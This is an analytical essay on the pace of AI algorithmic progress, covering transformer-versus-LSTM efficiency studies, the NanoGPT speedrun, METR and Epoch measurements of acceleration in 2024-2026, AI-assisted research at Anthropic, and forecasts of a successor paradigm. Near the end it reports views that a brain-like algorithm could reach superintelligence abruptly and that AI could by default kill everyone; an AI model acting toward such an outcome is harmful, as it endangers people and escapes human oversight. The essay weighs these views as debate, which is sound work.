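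Earlier research gives the 2025 result mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies that report little change in the scaling exponent from one architecture to another, including *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017), which found power laws in LSTM language models. That paper did not cite the transformer, so it is weak evidence about the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol did compare the two designs and found that transformers scaled better. Nobody has published the obvious test, which is to train well-tuned LSTMs at a thousand times the scale of the 2025 experiments.

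Data is the largest gap. The team ran no experiments on it and left it out of the total of 3,360 because the published estimates were too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it directly. They took one publicly documented way of building and training a model from each year between 2019 and 2025, and one public collection of text from each year, and trained models on the combinations. They then compared how well the models answered fairly easy test questions, since losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a gain of 12, and six years of better models gave 3.7. (The match with the figure for rebalancing is a coincidence.)

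This fits the finding that changes to the transformer since 2017 have saved little computing power. But it undermines the idea that nearly all the gains came from two large changes, because better data comes mostly from many separate efforts to collect, extract and filter text. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

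They also think that efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on models. Larger training runs tend to fail, for instance because the weight updates explode or memory runs out, and many refinements exist to prevent that. Such a refinement might show almost no efficiency gain (a factor close to 1) in an ablation on a tiny network, yet without it nobody could have trained a network large enough to benefit from the transformer's growing advantage.

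### Replies to the study

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes largely accepts the result. He attributes most of the progress in the core learning method to the transformer, with perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. An earlier draft put that factor at 3 to 5, but Byrnes raised it after readers objected. He considers better data, longer contexts and reasoning training important but treats them separately.

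Dario Amodei gave quite a different account in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds many small improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes medium ones of 2-fold and occasionally very large ones of 10-fold, and guessed that together they now amount to about a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years and can't find improvements that would account for it. One suggested explanation is double counting. When a company buys more chips, coordinating them gets harder, and the share of their capacity that it uses might drop from 60% to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, the company could record a 1.5-fold gain, although the only lasting change is that it has more chips.

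The disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle. Amodei has seen work that his company has not published, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models. Some of Byrnes's readers also pointed out that Amodei gave 4 as the current rate, not the rate for all seven years.

One reader made a more concrete objection, listing more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The reader estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, improved efficiency by a factor of about 2. Gundlach replied that the study covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023 because its aim was to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues. That is a fair defence of the study, but it means the 88% figure does not cover more recent progress.

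*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), a reply from the research group Forethought, argues that Gundlach and colleagues were wrong to treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Of two papers that studied it at larger scale, one estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates don't agree well, but in both papers the gain grows with computing power. If they are right, a modification to the existing transformer has the same property that made the transformer itself so valuable, and gains that grow with scale don't require a completely new design.

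The 88% also depends on what counts as one change. The study treats the move from LSTM to transformer as a single step, although the transformer arrived in stages. Measuring attention, self-attention and the remaining ideas in the 2017 paper separately might split the 352 into several smaller gains, or show that one idea supplied nearly all of it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The results are very different in the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and use eight chips of a specified type. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026) covers 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record was less than 5% faster than the one before.

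A METR researcher, with help from Claude, sorted the records by how original the idea was. "Shallow" changes include updating a software library or adjusting a setting. "Moderate" changes require some expertise, "deep" changes are new or adapt an idea from another field, and "breakthroughs" are new research that others adopt widely. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. If the speedups from each category multiply, deep changes and breakthroughs contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. On that assumption, shallow and moderate changes produced 89% of the gain, measured in doublings of speed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute almost exactly the same share to two large changes.

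The labels describe how hard an idea was for the submitter to think of, which can hide a lot of earlier work. One record gained 30% from FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention. METR points out that the tool is sophisticated and that the contribution was essentially switching to it. Overall, ideas that contestants took directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. Early contestants were largely catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an idea that originated in the contest, compared with a third of later records.

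Developers have since used Muon, an early invention from the contest, in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so some of what contestants find carries over to larger models. Other tricks may work only for a model of this size and this target. The record also leaves out every idea that failed, which makes progress look easier than it was.

It is still surprising that contestants found a factor of 31 when the four later components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave 1.33. Faster software explains little of the difference, since nearly all the gains came from needing fewer calculations, according to the LessWrong post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The contestants probably achieved more partly because they began from an inefficient program and partly because they tried far more things, including methods invented after 2023. Their success is good evidence that there are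 more small improvements to find than a handful of ablations suggests.

But the two results are compatible, because the speedrun began with a transformer. It shows how much people can save once they have a good design, but it doesn't show how much they would have saved by refining LSTMs instead.

### Why a new design can look unimpressive at first

In 2017 nobody had trained a language model with 10^22 operations. At small computing budgets the transformer was less than 10 times as efficient as the LSTM, and Ho and colleagues cite research in which the LSTM was more efficient at small scale. A researcher who compared the two at a single small size could reasonably have concluded that the transformer was a useful refinement. Its advantage became overwhelming only because companies later spent far more on training.

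This helps the case for a new paradigm, because a better alternative to today's language models could already exist and look mediocre only because nobody has tried it with enough computing power. LeCun's JEPAs, for example, have so far run on small robotic and simulated tasks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may similarly depend on new architectures. But their record contains only one change of architecture, too few to show how often such changes happen or whether another is available. Mediocre early results are also not a good sign in themselves. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

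People who expect continued improvement can point out that the transformer did the same task as the LSTM, only more efficiently. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM with a few hundred times the computing power would have predicted text equally well. By this measure, the field's most important recent design change was a difference of degree, though large enough to determine which models were practical to build. Getting the benefit also took years of modest work on data, stability and the balance between model size and amount of data.

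Compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure the abilities that critics consider missing, such as learning on the job. Past efficiency gains are therefore mainly evidence about how quickly the present approach can improve at what it already does.

It does suggest that a proposed replacement is better judged by how fast it improves with computing power than by how well it performs at one size. Measuring this need not be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips that were already several generations old. Anyone with a new design for predicting text could publish a curve showing how it improves with computing power. For a JEPA, which doesn't predict tokens, the curve would have to show success on tasks instead.

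## What changed when progress sped up between 2024 and 2026

The efficiency gains up to 2023 reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. From 2024, models gained new abilities faster than before, and for almost two years they did so while their loss hardly changed. No leading company said it had replaced the transformer, so these years are the most direct test so far of whether improvements within one approach can change what models do.

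### The break in 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI measures progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores about 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores about 150. The units are arbitrary, like those of IQ, so the index can show that progress sped up on this scale but not that models became twice as intelligent.

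Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% starting in April 2024, five months before o1 came out. That date is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to only a few leading models a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful study of the question. It uses four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. To put models that took different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch estimated each model's chance of answering a question correctly as

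P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the test.

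Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate. The data also can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of the extra computing power that developers began to use for each answer at about the same time.

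The analysis found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The analysis also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

This exception counts against the view that reasoning training made models better at everything. A computer can grade WeirdML answers automatically, so difficulty in checking them can't explain it. If Epoch's guess is right, progress sped up mainly on the kinds of work that developers trained for, much as *A Bear Case* had predicted. But models still improved on WeirdML's unfamiliar problems at the same rate as before.

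### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern in units that are easier to picture. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50% time horizons of successive models on software tasks as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

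METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Its 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and put the doubling time for models of 2024 and 2025 at about four months, or about 8-fold growth a year. Using 2025 models alone gives about three months. Epoch estimates a smaller acceleration in METR's data, 40%, so the estimated speedup depends a good deal on how one fits the trend.

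METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. People often misread a 12-hour time horizon as meaning that a model can work alone for 12 hours.

METR has also started to run out of hard tasks. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that the time horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. So the time horizons are good evidence of faster progress up to 2025 but poor evidence about 2026.

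Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also thinks much of the recent gain came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify a model's work. He counts this as a victory for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. People who expect continued improvement can accept his point about tools, since they count better tools as part of that improvement.

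Data from inside the companies support Marcus's doubts about reliability. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). So on everyday research, a time horizon of a few hours looks more realistic than one of 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

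But agents have also improved quickly at real work. The 46% rate had been 23% in March, and the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder tasks, these figures understate the progress.

### New abilities at the same loss

OpenAI's loss figures show that little of the earlier progress came from better prediction. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's best model grew 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

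On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. He still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

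*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report from the Chinese outlet IT之家, gives the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but they are 22 points apart on Epoch's index, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

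Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even though the model is just as good. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. However, the change came before GPT-4o, so it can't explain the large differences in ability between GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

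Lowering loss is therefore not the only way to give models new abilities. Pretraining still mattered, because reasoning training requires a model that already reasons well some of the time. OpenAI says GPT-4 reasoned well enough in writing to motivate the company to train that ability directly.

OpenAI also had practical reasons to concentrate on post-training. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, which would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Reasoning training could improve models with less computing power. The article described the smaller pretraining run as a pause in the growth of pretraining, and researchers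 at Epoch expected the growth to resume with GPT-6.

### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss started falling faster with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

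The ratio makes the change look stranger than it was, because the slow period was unusually slow. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within a year of each other, so the pace of 2026 is at most about twice as fast as that earlier step. Still, under a scaling law, loss falls more and more slowly as it nears its floor if computing power grows steadily, so something besides steady scaling must have happened.

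Pachocki writes that once OpenAI began using a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model started solving open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Small gains can carry a model past a threshold, but one example doesn't show that reaching this loss caused the model's success. Mowshowitz notes that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. The 0.76 model also had post-training, whose effects the loss doesn't measure.

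Other companies have made similar progress in pretraining. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's tokenizer, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic's loss has also fallen, though its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies use different data.

### A backlog of research, or AI's help?

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's fall in loss is that several delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026) makes this case from public information in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong page. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more chips than its recent models had used. GPT-6.2 came five or six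 months after Spud, which was enough time for another large training run, since outsiders think the largest take three or four months.

OpenAI's explanation is much the same. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The loss figures are also consistent with this explanation. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older, so part of the fall in loss only reversed the rise that came when OpenAI went back to cheaper base models.

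The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A backlog of stored ideas and spare chips seems the best explanation for now. If so, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas help from AI could keep the fall going. The slowdown had not obviously begun by November, since OpenAI has an internal model, left out of METR's fit, with a still lower loss.

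The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is stronger at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast summarises the findings, which METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. More computing power did not explain the speed-up, and METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not have sustained it for so long.

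Outsiders can check little of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80%. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The main public evidence is a graph of scores on Anthropic's index, which people have interpreted in several ways.

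One alternative explanation is that Anthropic trained a larger model, since Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than the Opus models before it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that progress sped up 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the break in the trend comes at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6. The later break gives a higher figure because the steeper line then consists almost entirely of the jump to Mythos. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, as one would expect if size explained most of the jump.

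Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for a one-off jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and gets a figure of 1.63 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, whose scores METR included, rule this out. Some lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, though it may well be less than twofold.

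The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. A comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the public index by company and shows that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up in the same way until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the overall frontier speeding up twice and becoming four times as fast. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

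This is a serious objection, and Kaplan's figures fit it. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's score rose by 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, which is almost exactly its rate before the break. The objection also weakens METR's argument from duration. OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 lasted well over a year without much help from agents, so a new training method evidently can sustain an acceleration. But Claude became able to write code alone for hours at about the time Anthropic's pace changed, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The redacted evidence may show this, but outsiders can't tell.

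OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect of AI on research so far. On its internal version of the ECI, the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly more than the 14 that Epoch measured for the frontier since late 2024. Its researchers said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Those in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, while some in pretraining said they had worked out parts of the design with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But researchers do value the agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the agents.

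Oddly, OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast while its index score rose at nearly the usual rate. Better pretraining may take time to show up in finished models, or benchmark scores may now miss the most important gains. METR found that AI's scores in mathematics were not rising much faster than before, even as models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What is known about the designs

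Anyone can download and inspect open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts transformer with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has the same general form. So does gpt-oss, a smaller open model that OpenAI released that August. In Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, Alibaba replaced ordinary attention in three of every four layers with a mechanism that carries forward a fixed-size summary, and it kept this design in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. This partly restores the recurrence that the transformer removed in 2017, but the models still look much like transformers and learn in the same way.

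These changes save computing power, especially on long texts, but they didn't cause the speed-up in 2024. DeepSeek's R1, the best-documented example of that speed-up, has the same architecture as V3, so a change in post-training was enough to produce a large gain in ability, at least in mathematics and programming.

The closed models of 2026 are harder to classify. Google described Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a mixture-of-experts transformer. OpenAI called GPT-4 "Transformer-style" in 2023 but withheld nearly everything else about its architecture, and its post on loss doesn't describe the design of its newer models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. If a GPT-5 a hundred times larger than GPT-4 would have needed 10^27 operations, then GPT-4 used about 10^25, and most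 of these Claude models used no more than about ten times that. Anthropic's progress therefore didn't depend on an enormous training run for every model, but these limits on compute don't show how the models were designed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether the architecture of their leading models changed in 2026. OpenAI's two years of stored-up research could have included dozens of small refinements, a substantially new network, or both. Both companies' loss curves do rule out the most radical change, which would have been to abandon text prediction. A model has a pretraining loss only if it assigns probabilities to text, so the base models behind the 2026 results still learned by predicting text, which LeCun and Sutton regard as the wrong foundation.

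## How much delay a new paradigm would cause

If the critics are right that language models will never become generally intelligent, however much developers improve them, then the arrival of AGI depends on how long it takes to find a successor. Many people conclude that AGI must be decades away in that case. Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long the search would take in his post on Astral Codex Ten.

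### Alexander's forecast

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last comparable advance came a years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is

P = t / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, and the chance within nine years is 50%. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance of one within five years is 5/(16 + 5), or about 24%. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

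The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer is more than 27 years away, and a 10% chance that it is more than 81 years away. So Alexander has a good argument against confidence that a new paradigm is far off, but his numbers don't justify confidence that one is near.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an equivalent formula in 1993. He reasoned that someone who observes a process at no special moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life, so there is an even chance that at least half of it remains. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

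Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's argument works only for a process whose age is unknown. Once you know the age, you should rule out shorter durations and otherwise keep whatever you already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula then gives the right answer only if you know of no relevant time scale. For example, in 1996 it gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, a 10% chance of winning again by 2005. Giving each of 30 clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26%. (They won in 2005.)

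Toby Ord has defended Lindy's law as useful guidance when people know little about lifespans, according to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024). People know somewhat more than that about AI research. A commenter on *A Bear Case* expects that around 2030 companies will no longer be able to increase their spending on computing power, and that growth in computing power will then slow to the pace of improvements in chips. If big advances depend on growing computing power, they are more likely before 2030 than after it, and Lindy's law can't reflect that difference.

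### Which advances count

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of landmark. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, generalise the formula to several past events. If S events have occurred in the T years since the first of them, the chance of no further event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With a single event, this gives the same answer as Lindy's law. Applying it to landmarks from Alexander's own list produces very different forecasts.

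| Landmarks counted | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Even odds within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (2024) | 60% | 83% | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 25% | 53% | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16% | 38% | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 5% | 14% | 59 years |
| Perceptron, deep learning and transformer together | 14% | 37% | 15 years |

The estimate in the last row uses more evidence than the others, but it is still fragile. The formula adds one imaginary event so that it works when there is only one real event to count. Sevilla and Erdil leave that event out of a worked example about earthquakes in Chile, and leaving it out here increases the time needed to reach a 50% chance from 15 years to 24. They also warn that the rule overstates the chance of an event when the record is short and there are reasons to expect a long wait.

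The estimated delay could also be too long if the next landmark already exists but looks mediocre at small scale, since part of the wait would then be over.

### Harder ideas, and more of them

The formula does not account for the possibility that the easiest ideas come first. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, he expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also objects that such rules treat each year as equally promising even though technology improves, but adds that they typically overestimate the chance of something unprecedented.

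Having more researchers helps only if enough of them look for alternatives. Alexander says that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, which weakens his reply. But investors are now putting large sums into other companies. The publication Transformer reports that David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised more than $1 billion for a company called Ineffable Intelligence, and that the world-model company World Labs raised $1 billion. OpenAI also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

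A more serious problem is that one advance may not be enough, as another commenter on *A Bear Case* pointed out. In Sevilla and Erdil's model, the chance of two advances within t years is the square of the chance of one. If AGI needs two more advances on the scale of the transformer, the chance of getting both within three years is only about 6%, and it reaches 50% after about 22 years. Hassabis gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, so he could get very different dates depending on whether it is one or two.

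### From an idea to a working system

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly get enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. He seems right about the chips.

But a new approach may need different data. Oliver Cameron, chief executive of the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they would need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Such video is much harder to collect than text, so startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Gathering enough data could take years, even for a company with all the computing power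 it wanted.

This objection matters less for an approach that learns from its own experience in simulation, but Javed's point about the cost of building simulations would then apply.

### Would the successor continue the old trend?

The delay may be shorter than the wait for a new paradigm, because language models may keep improving in the meantime. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019 and applies Lindy's law to it, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years and a 50% chance that it lasts at least another seven. If the end of the trend and the arrival of the next paradigm were independent, the paradigm would come first about 46% of the time, in which case it might cause no delay.

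Alexander goes further, saying that when an old paradigm has stopped turning scale into results efficiently, a new one has historically let scaling continue. If progress in language models stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. He then expects the new approach to start where language models stopped and improve at the same rate, so the existing trend would remain the best forecast.

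Recent history partly supports this. When OpenAI's pretraining loss stopped falling, reasoning training was already available, and models improved faster than before. But reasoning training built on the models that pretraining had produced. A system that learns in a completely different way might start far behind existing models.

Alexander's example of the airspeed record shows that progress can also stall for a long time. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. The rewards for better AI are much larger, but investors who had lost a lot of money on language models might hesitate to fund the next idea. Alexander gives no evidence that the confusion would last months rather than years.

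In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis estimates that the missing insights are few but 5 to 15 years away, and that AI will by default kill everyone within a year of somebody finding the right approach. Kwa replied that this would require about eight years' worth of progress in one. By comparison, progress in reducing loss had sped up less than twofold when transformers replaced LSTMs. He gave even odds that another big architectural innovation would change only the rate of progress, and thought any jump might be small. If AGI was still some way off, he thought it more likely that a moderately different design would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

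Kwa thinks a new paradigm would bring AGI sooner than the old trend would. If eight years of progress remained when the new design took over, a 1.5-fold to 2-fold speed-up would cut that to between four and a little over five years, enough to offset a stall of about three to four years.

### Byrnes's next paradigm

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed case for an abrupt change. Byrnes thinks language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that the human cortex proves such a core exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet it has produced farming, science and computers without any redesign. A person can also learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, without any research to adapt the brain to it.

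Byrnes expects someone to find an algorithm of this kind, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Once the approach was doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Superintelligence might therefore arrive before most people had heard of the new approach.

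Byrnes expects such a fast rise mainly because little would be left to work out once researchers had found the simple core. He adds that language models get human knowledge easily by imitating text, whereas a brain-like system would have to build up its knowledge on its own, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything useful. He compares this to AlphaZero, which he says took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player but very little more to go far beyond it.

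The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in a comment on the post. He argues that the transition would be smoother because developers would build weaker versions first, combine them with language models and train them partly by imitation. He also expects someone with a large cluster of chips to automate much of AI research more than a year before a single graphics card could train a superintelligence. For AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

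The history of language models doesn't settle this. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that researchers get close to the limit of a method quickly, which would favour a sudden rise, but he calls the evidence weak. He notes that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 100 to better algorithms, software and data. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm would not depend on training data, but even without the eightfold gain from data, better algorithms and software account for a factor of about 12, and those improvements took years to find.

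Greenblatt's reply seems stronger, because companies would have a strong incentive to sell an early hybrid. But he assumes that the new algorithm can be combined with a language model and that weak versions are useful. If neither is true, Byrnes's scenario is hard to rule out.

### If AI helps with the search

Even if language models fall short of AGI, they could help bring it about sooner. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that a language model might invent a way to solve continual learning "because it's a researcher", though he doubts this will happen soon. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools like programming libraries and search engines.

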